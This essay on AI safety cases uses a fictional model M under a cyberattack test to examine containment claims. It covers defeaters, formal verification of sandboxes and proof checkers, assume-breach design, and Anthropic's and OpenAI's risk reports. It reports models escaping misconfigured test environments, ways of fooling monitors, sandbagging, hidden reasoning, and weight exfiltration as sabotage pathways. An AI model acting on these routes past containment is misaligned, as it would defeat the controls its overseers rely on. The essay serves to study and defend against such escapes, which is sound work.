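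The method also requires authors to weigh their evidence. "The scanner reported no route" describes what the engineers measured, while "there is no route" is what they would like to conclude. To get from one to the other, they ask how likely the report would be if the conclusion were true, compared with how likely it would be if the conclusion were false. One measure of this is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

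where E is the evidence and C is the claim. If the worry is an ordinary open port, a working scanner would probably find it, so a clean report is much more likely when there is no open port and the measure is high. If the worry is a flaw unknown to anyone, the scanner would report nothing in either case. The two probabilities are then almost equal, the measure is close to zero, and the clean report says very little about A1. Bloomfield and colleagues do not insist on numbers, and M's engineers could reach this conclusion without any.

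The method's creators call its overall standard *indefeasible* confidence. The safety case's authors must be confident that the top claim is true and that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change their minds. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess this from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, dialectical examination (structured debate between supporters and critics) and residual risk. Taken literally, the standard is impossible for A1 to meet, since somebody may always discover a new flaw. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement may rest on hazard analysis, which nobody can declare perfect. The standard can reasonably be read as requiring the authors to answer every known doubt and to search hard enough that they would have found any other credible one.

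In Assurance 2.0, each claim is true, false or *unsupported*. When someone raises a doubt about a claim, that claim and everything that depends on it immediately become unsupported, and the case remains open until the engineers have dealt with the doubt. A suspicious log entry would therefore leave the top claim about M's test unsupported while the engineers investigated it. GSN leaves its users to decide what status a claim has during an investigation. If the engineers confirm the doubt, they have to change the argument, and perhaps the environment, or else justify accepting the risk. If they refute it, they can keep it on file for later reviewers who have the same worry.

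One way to refute a defeater is with another defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues imagine an electrician who argues that a new light works because its bulb, switch and wiring all work. A critic objects that any of the three might be about to fail. The electrician can defeat this objection for the bulb by showing that it is a long-life LED, but cannot do the same for the switch or the wiring. The objection therefore stands and reveals a fault in the original claim, which did not mention the future. The electrician should claim instead that the light works now and will keep working for a stated time.

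Authors using Assurance 2.0 may still be tempted to relabel an awkward claim as an assumption, because an assumption counts as true without a supporting argument. However, they must justify the assumption in writing, and if a critic attaches a defeater, the assumption becomes unsupported until someone replies.

### The defeaters of A1

M's engineers can now restate A1 with a time limit, claiming that nothing in the environment will be able to reach the outside network during the three months of the test. Their evidence is the scan, the configuration records and a trial in which security staff attacked the barriers. The table lists ten defeaters for this invented case and the status each might have shortly before the test.

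| Defeater | Kind | Evidence that would answer it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has set a firewall rule wrongly and left a route out | Rebutting | Test connections from every machine, and a second team's check of the live rules | Answered |
| The supplier hosting the environment thinks "closed" permits its own maintenance link | Rebutting | The supplier's written confirmation, and a test of its equipment | Open |
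| A practice computer holds a shared credential that unlocks an administrators' connection | Rebutting | A list of every key issued, and a search of the environment for them | Answered |
| The barrier software has a flaw that nobody has found | Rebutting | A second barrier of a different design | Residual |
| The second barrier shares software with the first, so one flaw could open both | Undercutting | A review of everything the two barriers have in common | Open |
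| The scanner skipped some machines and reported them as clear | Undermining | A repeat scan with a planted route that the scanner must find | Answered |
| The scan covered an earlier configuration | Undermining | A record tying the scan to the configuration M will use | Answered |
| M can find weaknesses that the scanner and the security staff cannot | Undercutting | A trial against an attacker at least as good as M | Open |
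| Several copies of M cooperate and combine permissions that are harmless separately | Undercutting | A trial with several copies working together | Open |
| Staff change the network after the scan | Undercutting | Approval for every change, and an alarm for unapproved ones | Answered |

With four doubts open, A1 is unsupported and the developer has no argument for starting the test. The engineers can settle the question about the supplier in an afternoon. They can also find out what the two barriers share. They were willing to accept the unknown flaw as a residual risk because a second barrier stood behind the first. If both barriers run on the same kernel, that reason no longer holds and they have to reconsider.

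The doubt about M's skill is much harder to answer. The engineers want to know whether the barriers would withstand an attacker as good as M, and M may be the only such attacker they have. Letting M attack a copy of the environment would require a separate containment argument for the copy. It would be better to change the environment by physically disconnecting the machines from every outside network. A flaw in the firewall would then no longer provide a way out, however good M is at finding it. The supplier would lose its maintenance link, and staff would have to work on site. The remaining doubts would be fewer, and would concern hidden wireless hardware and things people carry in and out.

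### Defeaters in AI safety cases

M's test scores would eventually be used in an inability argument like the one in a template published in 2024. The template's main claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Its two subclaims are that the system would not make attackers significantly more effective at conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. In a 2025 study of confidence in safety cases, Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the template and drew up a checklist of defeaters for such arguments. A1 belongs to the separate argument that running the test is safe.

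Google DeepMind's scheming case for Gemini 2.5 included some defeaters that the company had found itself. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for more. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months and had little contact with the company. They read the case separately before discussing it. Two of them then went through the argument step by step, taking one branch each and criticising each other's findings.

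The case depended partly on the premise that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

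The CrowdStrike failure is the better counterexample because Knight Capital's loss was well below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do great damage. But because both were accidents, they are weaker evidence that a schemer could get a change it chose past those controls.

The reviewers also described ways an internally deployed model could cause severe harm. In one, an employee misconfigures a test sandbox, giving the model too much access or leaving it connected to the internet. To exploit this, the model needs to be good at hacking and carrying out long plans, but it doesn't need stealth or much situational awareness. Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness would therefore give little reassurance. The reviewers recommend planning for human error. They add that many copies of a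 model, each with limited permissions, might together have nearly as much access as a network administrator. The entries on misconfiguration and cooperating copies in M's table are general versions of these concerns.

Google DeepMind had described its own defeaters as important but maintained that its case would hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues took this to mean that the company accepted the defeaters as residual, and objected that it had neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. In one they criticised the reliance on evaluations, and in another the reliance on human oversight. In the last they argued that no amount of product testing can make up for missing evidence about the organisation and processes behind the product. This also applies to A1, because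 a scan tests the environment but not how staff approve changes to it.

### RobotCorp and the assumption that could not fail

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a fictional robotics company, RobotCorp, that wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. To support this, the RobotCorp team keeps Google DeepMind's inability argument and adds physical limits on the robots and a system for checking the agent's code.

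The team listed eighteen defeaters:

| What the defeaters attack | Number | Unresolved | Rated high | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control measures | 4 | 3 | 2 | The agent may act faster than oversight can respond; the parts of the checking system may share a way of failing |
| Inability argument | 11 | 11 | 3 | The model may recognise a test and change its behaviour; added tools and memory may make it stealthier |
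| Structure of the case | 3 | 3 | 1 | Nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 target; employees may change how they work as they get used to the agent |

Seventeen of the eighteen doubts were unresolved. The team regarded them as showing where it needed more evidence, rather than as signs that the case would fail. That many unresolved doubts would make the case a poor basis for deploying the agent. But the team's view is defensible because it had changed the decision the case was meant to support, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls.

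The remaining defeater challenged an assumption that RobotCorp had inherited from Google DeepMind, that human oversight works as well on an AI as it does on employees. The team found the assumption difficult to prove wrong, because it included no quantity and no measurement could count against it. They withdrew it because "an argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case", but kept it in the file, marked as withdrawn, so that later readers could see what had changed.

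The replacement claim, which a test could refute, is that the checking system catches at least a proportion E of the harmful changes that a specified adversary attempts, with few enough false alarms for the developers to keep working. The adversary writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, has read all the code, knows how the review works and can spread an attack over many changes. To test the claim, RobotCorp would plant harmful changes and count how many the system caught.

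The new claim resolved four of the ten doubts about oversight. For example, critics had objected that the agent might be a better programmer than its reviewers, and that it could produce more code than they could read. Both objections assumed that the case relied on reviewers outwitting the agent, which it no longer did. The team answered three doubts about timing separately, with answers that included a rule for model updates. It answered the other three in part, answered them elsewhere in the case, or deliberately left them unanswered.

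The new claim is better than the old assumption, but RobotCorp has not yet shown it to be true, because E has no value and nobody has gathered the evidence. The claim also still assumes containment, since it defines the adversary as unable to write to the environment where the checks run or alter the record that traces each change. RobotCorp has replaced an untestable assumption about oversight with reliance on a barrier around its tools, which it can at least test.

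The objection that ended the oversight assumption would also apply to a claim that the environment is "adequately isolated", but not to A1 as worded, because a single outgoing connection would refute A1. A developer should therefore say what evidence would prove a containment claim false, and make sure someone could observe that evidence. If M could alter the network logs, A1 could be false without anyone finding out.

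### Who should look for doubts

Developers know the system best, so they can find doubts that an outsider would miss. The RobotCorp team found its first defeaters by checking the logic, reviewing the inherited doubts, brainstorming and drafting the case. It then found others through more structured exercises. In one, the team looked for *felicitous falsehoods*, simplifications that are untrue but close enough to the truth to be useful. None of the four candidates it tested from the inherited argument qualified, and three became defeaters. In another, the team compared the case with British government guidance on employees who turn against their employer. It realised that it had not considered whether the agent might influence staff or help an outsider gain access, gaps that would not have been easy to see by examining the argument alone.

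Developers also have reasons to stop looking for doubts. They want to run the test or release the model, and they get used to the weaknesses of their own systems. Barrett and colleagues' review found substantial concerns missing from Google DeepMind's own list, but it took about four person-months. The reviewers spent part of that time reconstructing information that the company had not published, such as a description of the system and how it might cause harm. Outsiders examining A1 would need the firewall settings and the supplier's contract, which a developer will not want to publish. The reviewers suggest giving trusted outsiders controlled access to such material.

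This evidence has limits. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0 and worked on both the review and the RobotCorp study, and neither project compared the method with a rival on the same case. The results may therefore owe more to the people who used the method than to the method itself. The reviewers also found some parts less productive than others. Two of them weighed the evidence formally and thought the exercise valuable, but said its results were not directly useful.

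Language models can propose defeaters too. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested this on assurance cases for two systems, and the models identified known defeaters and plausible ones that nobody had foreseen. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result probably understates what they can now do. A model can also produce doubts faster than engineers can investigate them, and under Assurance 2.0 each one keeps the case open. Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose ranking doubts by how much damage each would do to the argument, how likely it is to prove correct and how much work it would take to resolve.

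The RobotCorp team worried that an agent involved in its own safety case might leave out hazards or play down doubts. It also refused to treat a checking tool as independent if the agent had helped write it, because the tool might have the agent's blind spots. For the same reasons, M's developer could accept suggestions from M or a closely related model, but should not treat their failure to find a doubt as evidence for A1.

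### The doubt that nobody has listed

Diemert and colleagues raise the most obvious objection to their own method, which is that it leaves readers wondering whether all the doubts have been found, rather than whether the sub-claims fully support the main claim, as in an ordinary safety case. In 2015, Goodenough described an eliminative argument as one that identifies all sources of doubt. The 2023 paper, which he co-wrote, only requires safety case writers to argue further that they are unlikely to have missed anything relevant, for example because experienced people used a systematic method, and to report any remaining doubt as a risk.

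The strength of that further argument depends on the subject. M's engineers issued all the credentials, so they can list and check every one. They can also trace each cable to its end. But they can't list software flaws that nobody has discovered. Adding an entry for "any other flaw" would make the table formally complete, but nobody would know how to investigate it.

Defenders can reply that hazard analysis can also miss possibilities, and engineers rely on it anyway. Other people can also add to a written list of doubts, which they can't do with an unstated belief that the environment is closed. This is a good answer when the danger is accidental, but M's task during the test is to search for weaknesses, so it may find the flaw that the engineers missed. A good record of finding the doubts that mattered in aircraft or railway signalling is therefore weaker evidence that engineers have found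 the ones that matter for A1.

M's engineers should not mark the completeness of their list as "OK". At most, they can record it as a residual doubt, along with who accepted it and why. They can also limit what depends on the list being complete, by disconnecting the machines and keeping nothing in the environment that would be dangerous if it got out.

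## Containment as a property to be proved

The scan and the security staff's trial support A1 only while M is no better than they are at finding weaknesses. A mathematical proof does not depend on the attacker's skill. Suppose the engineers prove that a gateway program forwards messages only to the practice computers, whatever message it receives. The proof covers every message M could send, including any that a more capable M might choose. Proof appeals to people who expect models to keep improving, because the guarantee would be as good for M's successors as for M.

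### A proof that covers every action

Moon and Varshney apply this idea to the agent framework. They begin with a typed interface, which sets out a fixed list of the kinds of action the model can request and the form each request must take. For example, a request to read a file must include a path.

The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the state s before an action, the action a, any *boundary event* e it produces, and the state s′ afterwards. A boundary event is an effect outside the framework. Such a condition can express a rule that the agent may read only files in its own folder, but not a rule against deceiving people, because somebody would have to interpret what the model's words mean.

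Moon and Varshney then replace the model with an empty procedure. They work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. When a Dafny procedure has no body, the checker has to allow for every value it could return, which here means every action on the list. The resulting theorem has the form

for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … and every step i: Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

and has no premise about the model's training, aims or skill.

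The proof compares a detailed description of how the framework operates with a simplified version that Dafny has shown to obey the policy whatever actions it receives. The two start in matching states. Whenever the detailed version takes a step, the simplified version can take a matching step in response to the same action, and if the simplified step complies with the policy, so does the detailed one. By induction, no sequence of actions produces a forbidden event.

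Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. The policy lets an agent read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools and take a limited number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs for two example agents, and Dafny checked each path through the program in 2.5 seconds or less. Dafny then compiled the verified program into Python. When Moon and Varshney sent the Python program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

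The demonstration is small, and Moon and Varshney accept that they have yet to show the method works on frameworks with dozens of actions. The kind of action matters even more than the number. If one action were "run this command in a shell", the proof would show that the framework passes commands to the shell correctly, but it would not cover what those commands do.

### Limits enforced outside the model

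Developers can put the limits outside the model even where they cannot prove everything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A *reference monitor* checks every request against an explicit policy before the system acts on it. The monitor, the policy, the operating system and the sandbox form the *trusted computing base*, the parts that have to work correctly for the system to be secure. These parts also have to withstand any attack by the model.

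One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will break out anyway. The paper replies that the July 2026 incident at OpenAI happened where the barriers departed from established principles, such as *complete mediation*, which requires every request to pass through the monitor. This is a fair reading of the incident, but defenders could give the same reply after any escape, because somebody will always have failed to apply some principle.

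The paper's better argument is that explicit policies improve predictably. If the monitor works correctly, removing a permission never re-enables something the policy already forbade. Developers have no comparable assurance when they retrain a model. However, they still have to write the right policy. According to the paper, translating an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" into formal rules and showing that the two agree is an open problem.

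### What the proof leaves as assumption

To apply their theorem to a real agent, Moon and Varshney have to assume *effect exclusivity*, meaning the agent can affect the outside world only through the typed interface. A bug in Python, a flaw in the kernel or an ordinary oversight could make this assumption false without contradicting the theorem. In *SaltBench* (2026), a study of AI agents doing machine-checked software work, for example, the sandbox stopped the agent's shell commands from reading certain files. But the surrounding software had its own file-reading tool, which ran outside the sandbox, and the researchers noticed this only after obtaining the results they reported.

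The specification can also be wrong. In one of Moon and Varshney's runs, the model writing the specification could see the program's code. It wrote a rule that every tool the agent called must be on the approved list, but in that specification the list of tool calls was always empty, so the rule was true and protected nothing. Dafny accepted the proof, and three automatic checks of the specification's quality missed the problem. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, but a specification becomes trusted only after a person has reviewed it. Reviewers can still approve a wrong specification, according to the paper.

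An agent can still do harm through actions that a correct specification permits. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) estimates how often this matters for coding agents. The system runs each shell command in a disposable layer over the file system, observes which files and network addresses the command uses, and lets the effects through only if the policy allows them. The paper proves seven properties of this policy for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local machines. But no formal monitor could judge 28.2 percent of the recorded runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in another, because judging them required understanding the content. For example, an agent might put malicious code in a file it has permission to edit.

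Tether also relies on an unproved program that translates observed system calls into the terms of the policy. The team tested this program with random workflows and an AI attacker. The attacker succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts against an early version and in none after two rounds of repairs. These results are useful evidence, but their strength depends on the attacker's skill, just as M's scan does.

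Below all of this are the operating system and the hardware. The best-known proof at that level concerns seL4, a small operating system kernel. Its developers have proved that the C code matches its specification and, for some processors, that the compiled program does too. Their page *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they take for granted:

- about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and the correct management of caches and address translation
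- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel
- hardware that works to specification and that nobody has tampered with
- devices with direct access to memory, which must be absent or well behaved
- for the proof that secrets do not leak, a hardware model that includes every channel through which they could, although the developers know that it omits timing.

seL4's developers also warn that not every property holds on every platform and configuration, and that users may expect things of the kernel that nobody has proved.

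Some of these assumptions can be proved. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, down to the bytes the processor runs. The proof covers the start-up code, the assembly code and the disk's direct access to memory. AI agents wrote much of it, and the project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of kernel code. The proof still assumes that a mathematical model of the hardware is accurate, and the team found and fixed a bug in the standard model of the processor. The proof also does not yet show that one process cannot leak data to another.

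### Model M behind a proved layer

A typed interface would not be enough to contain M during its test. M's task is to break into the practice computers. If it succeeds, it can run its own programs on them without going through the interface, so effect exclusivity would fail.

The engineers should instead put the proved layer underneath the practice computers. They could run those computers and M's tools as virtual machines on a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. M would keep a full shell, and the proof would cover anything the virtual machines did.

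Amazon already uses a partly proved layer of this kind in its cloud. Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe about 330,000 lines of models and proofs for the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart. The proofs cover the main operations for managing virtual machines but not yet, for example, the management of attached devices. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that they assume a correct compiler and correct hardware. M's engineers could not simply borrow Amazon's theorem, which protects each machine's data from the others. They need to prove that the practice machines cannot send anything to the outside network. Their argument for A1 might then look like this:

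- A1 (now a goal): Nothing in the environment can reach the outside network during the three months.
  - P1 (proved): Whatever the virtual machines do, the hypervisor delivers their traffic only to machines on an approved list.
  - G4 (goal): The list contains only M's machine and the practice computers.
  - G5 (goal): No route to the outside bypasses the hypervisor.
  - G6 (goal): The host runs the version of the hypervisor that the engineers proved.
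  - A2 (assumption): The hardware and the unproved software beneath the hypervisor behave as the proof supposes.
  - A3 (assumption): The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.

The next table shows what happens to the earlier doubts about A1, and which doubts the proof introduces.

| Doubt | Effect of the proof | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| M can find flaws in the barrier that the scanner and staff cannot | Disappears for the proved code | P1 covers every action, but M may still find flaws beneath the hypervisor |
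| Several copies of M cooperate | Disappears | P1 covers all the virtual machines acting together |
| A shared credential unlocks an administrators' connection | Disappears | M cannot reach the connection unless it is on the list |
| The scan was incomplete or out of date | Mostly disappears | The engineers need the scan only to look for routes around the hypervisor |
| Someone has set a firewall rule wrongly | Moves | Someone may put the wrong machine on the approved list |
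| The supplier has a maintenance link | Remains | The link may bypass the hypervisor |
| A second barrier shares a weakness with the first | Remains | Both may depend on the same processor |
| Staff change the network | Remains | A new cable could provide another route |
| The specification leaves out something that matters | New | P1 would be true but too weak |
| The host runs a different version | New | The proof applies only to the version checked |
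| The checker accepts a false proof | New | P1 might be false |

The doubt about the checker is less remote than it used to be. seL4's developers think people should worry about the other assumptions first, because computers can check proofs easily, but that advice suits proofs written by people with no wish to cheat. In July 2026, the developers of Lean, the proof language used for Tether, repaired two faults that could let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. That fault did not affect the recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs, but the other, repaired six days later, did, according to Lean's notes for that repair. If M or a closely related model wrote the proof of P1, A3 would therefore depend partly on M's skill. The engineers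 could reduce this risk by using several independent checkers.

### A smaller assumption and its price

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a proof about a model of the world has not solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit". The speaker would rather spend the time working out what could go wrong. The table supports part of this criticism. The proof removes a large class of doubts about the hypervisor's code, but A1 now depends on the approved list, the host, the supplier and the checker.

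Defenders of proof can accept this and reply that the remaining assumptions are easier to check. seL4's developers argue that an explicit list reduces the work from many thousands of lines of code to a few small, specific pieces. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment from April 2026 that supports them. A Claude agent attacked a compression program that other AI agents had written and proved correct. In more than 105 million test runs, it found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software on which the proof relied. It also found a way to crash the program through a file reader that nobody had verified. Someone who had read the proof's assumptions would have known to check both places.

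Knowing where to look helps M's engineers. They need only a morning to compare the approved list with the machines in the room. But "the hardware works" is also listed as a single item, and they have no practical way to check it themselves.

Proof is also becoming easier, although *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) cautions that AI has reduced the effort of producing candidate proofs but not, by itself, the effort of establishing that they can be trusted. The lasting drawback is that containment makes the system less useful. In the runs that Tether could fully track, it stopped all 344 attacks but also interrupted 4.7 percent of the harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model to judge commands, interrupted 9.7 percent of harmless runs and missed about 8 percent of the attacks. When Sistla and colleagues gave Auto Mode their policy to read, it interrupted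 only 3.5 percent but missed about 11 percent. A formal monitor therefore need not be more obstructive than a language model that judges commands. However, these figures probably overstate Tether's performance, because the team had refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks.

How much the proof restricts M depends on which component the engineers formally verify. Verifying the hypervisor would let M keep its shell and tools, but the engineers would have to redo part of the proof whenever they changed the hypervisor. Verifying a narrow typed interface instead would deprive M of many of the methods a hacker uses. M might then score badly because of the interface, and the developer could wrongly conclude that M is harmless.

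## The case for not relying on containment

Even if M's engineers prove the hypervisor correct, a faulty processor or an unrecorded cable could still make A1 false. Some developers and researchers therefore want a safety case that would hold even if the model escaped. To build one, M's engineers would assume that A1 is false and ask what else would prevent harm.

Other safeguards might stop M or limit the damage. Or M might find the open route and not use it, because its training had made it unwilling to attack systems outside its task. The first is a security argument and the second is an argument about alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend.

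The top claim, G1, may have to change as well. It is that the test will not affect any outside system. If M gets out and breaks into a company's server, G1 is false, even if staff stop M ten minutes later and the harm is slight. An argument that assumes a breach and relies on staff to respond can support only a weaker claim, such as that the test will not seriously harm anybody outside. If A1 failed, G1 would still be true only if M did not use the route.

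### Assuming a breach

Security engineers "assume breach" when they design a system as though an attacker already controls part of it. OpenAI adopted this approach after the July 2026 incident, in which its models had no direct internet access but could reach a shared service that did. In the lessons section of its technical report, OpenAI warns that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective that together prevent attacks, detect them and limit the damage. It also expects models to attack the controls themselves, so the controls need protection too.

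OpenAI is rebuilding its research systems on this basis. Risky model code has to run inside a virtual machine. One set of network controls surrounds the sandbox and another surrounds the whole cluster of computers. Technical controls should stop a compromised service from altering its own network boundary. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when touched. With these measures, even a model that took over an entire cluster should have few or no ways out.

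M's engineers could do much the same. They could remove anything from the environment that would help M outside it, put alarms on the neighbouring networks, and give one person the authority and the means to end the test immediately. These measures would be useful even if A1 were false. But they are also barriers and monitors, so the developer would now be assuming that several safeguards will not fail together, instead of assuming that one barrier holds. This is an improvement only if the safeguards fail for different reasons, and two barriers running on the same kernel might fail for the same one.

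In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from a test environment that an outside company had misconfigured. The incident showed Anthropic that it had too few layers of protection. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had been relying largely on how the environment was configured. It now wants evaluators to verify that the sandbox is sealed, monitor the model in real time and state in the prompt what is out of bounds.

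A limit stated in the prompt works only if the model follows it, and the wording matters. Anthropic tells evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". Its models had been told they had no access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real. If M's staff told M that A1 was true and A1 then failed, M would have a reason to treat a real company's server as part of the exercise, so telling M about the assumption would make its failure more dangerous.

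### Means, motive and opportunity

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to organise arguments that do not all depend on barriers, taken from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model can do deliberate harm only if it has the *means* (the skill, including the skill to avoid detection), the *motive* (an inclination to do it) and the *opportunity* (permissions and safeguards that leave it a chance to succeed undetected). Containment is evidence about opportunity, but good evidence that any one of the three is missing would support a claim of safety.

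For M, the scheme might look like this:

| Factor | Question | Possible evidence | What could weaken the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Could M attack an outside system without staff noticing? | Poor results on tests of hacking and of concealment | M may underperform deliberately, or improve with better tools |
| Motive | Would M attack an outside system if it could? | M's behaviour when it appears to have an unwatched chance to misbehave; records of cheating in training | M may suspect that the chance is a test |
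| Opportunity | Could M reach an outside system before anyone stopped it? | The scan, the proof, and M's own supervised attempts to get out | M may find a flaw that everyone missed; staff may widen its permissions |

Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from lack of means to weaken first, because models keep improving. They think arguments from lack of opportunity will be much harder to defend once models are better than people at the relevant skills, especially programming and hacking. Such a model may find weaknesses in the systems built to constrain it, a possibility that M's engineers could not rule out with their scan and staff trial. They conclude that arguments from motive will probably matter most in the long run, and that relying only on controls to restrain a powerful misaligned model would be fragile.

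Their reasoning applies to firewalls, monitors and human reviewers, but not to a removed cable or to P1, which holds however skilled M is. M's developer can run the test in a disconnected room and rely mainly on M's lack of opportunity. A company that wants a model to do its research cannot do this, because the model will need extensive access to code, training systems and computing power, as Delaney and colleagues point out. The case for relying on motive is therefore strongest for models that are useful only with broad access.

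People can already defeat some of the monitoring that companies use on their agents. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing an AI agent, and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. METR nevertheless thinks current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The claim that models lack the opportunity to evade monitoring therefore depends on a limit to their abilities, since it assumes they have to do their planning where a monitor can read it.

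### Three arguments that could not stand alone

Anthropic once hoped to have separate arguments from capability, alignment and control, so that if one failed, the others would still support the claim of safety. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Sam Bowman, who led the company's first attempt to write a safety case for a deployed model, explains why this did not work. The paper describes a six-month study of the risk that Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage.

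The capability argument failed because, without monitoring, current models can "do a lot of quite scary things". The alignment argument almost worked: Bowman was fairly sure that the models had no hidden malign intentions, but he could not rule out rare cases in which something in the context made a model act out of character and gave it a chance to do damage. He thought Anthropic knew what a good control argument would require, but that no frontier developer had all the infrastructure for it. Control also involved awkward trade-offs with privacy and speed of response.

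In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) listed nine representative pathways to catastrophe, such as a model tampering with safety experiments or stealing its own weights. They then defended a few dozen small claims about the model and the safeguards, and used them to argue that the risk from each pathway was low. They concluded that the overall risk was very low but not fully negligible. METR and a separate team at Anthropic reviewed the work and agreed with the conclusion, though they disputed some details.

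This approach had practical benefits. The team talked to hundreds of people about who would notice a given action and how quickly they would respond. It also discovered that two or three pathways depended on a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking. But the small claims are not independent. If the arguments about several pathways rely on the same finding about the model's good behaviour, a defeater of that finding weakens them all.

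### Containment in Anthropic's later reports

Anthropic's reports have since come to depend more on evidence about motive. Two of the pilot's three general claims were that Opus 4 could not reliably complete very complex tasks and that it could not reliably hide its reasoning. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, begins with what earlier models and the training process would lead one to expect, and then turns to the alignment assessment. Its third argument is that the model could not undermine that assessment, which uses the limits of the model's skill to show that its good behaviour was genuine.

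Anthropic's August 2026 risk report does not require containment to hold. It covers eight pathways, including a model copying its own weights out of the company and a model running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company. Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that a model trying to do harm would probably need several attempts, at least one of which would happen where monitors could see it. Staff would then detect it and limit the damage. Sandboxes play a modest part in this argument. Anthropic lists them with automatic classifiers as safeguards on the most autonomous internal agents, alongside automated review of changes to infrastructure code.

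Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and carry out misconduct without leaving evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. He accepts that the claim is probably true for now, but he is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out or limit the harm afterwards. The doubt about limiting the harm is strong because a stolen copy would be out of the monitors' reach. The barrier around the weights is therefore still essential for at least that pathway.

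The argument also requires monitors to be present wherever the models run. Anthropic concedes that its monitoring missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to Anthropic, the earliest of the incidents it disclosed in July dated from April. The review that uncovered them began on 23 July, after more than one attempt had gone unnoticed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

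### A hundredfold fall

After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on the same kind of hacking task. The baseline used the short, generic prompt with which OpenAI evaluates research models. The rate of attempts could fall to less than 1 percent of that baseline when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and surrounding software. Preliminary experiments with the equivalent set-up for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found that the rate could fall by a similar amount.

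The result shows that a model's conduct depends heavily on its configuration. By changing that configuration, developers can make a breach less likely to lead to an attack without retraining the model or strengthening any barrier. They may also be unable to infer much about the product customers use from bad behaviour under a bare research prompt, or about a bare research model from good behaviour in the product.

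However, the figure is a ratio, and OpenAI does not give the underlying rate. If M attacked its surroundings in 2 percent of runs with a plain prompt, a hundredfold fall would leave 2 attacks in every 10,000 runs, and 50,000 runs would still produce about ten. OpenAI also says only that the tendency "can" fall this far, not that a developer should expect it to. Because OpenAI designed the evaluation around behaviour it had already seen, the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of misconduct.

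M's developer could not simply adopt the production set-up either. Tests of dangerous skills usually run without the normal safeguards, because their purpose is to measure the most the model can do. A prompt that makes M cautious might also lower its score. The developer could keep a clear statement of what is out of bounds and drop the general warnings against hacking, but would then have to measure the tendency again in that set-up.

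### When evidence about tendencies fails

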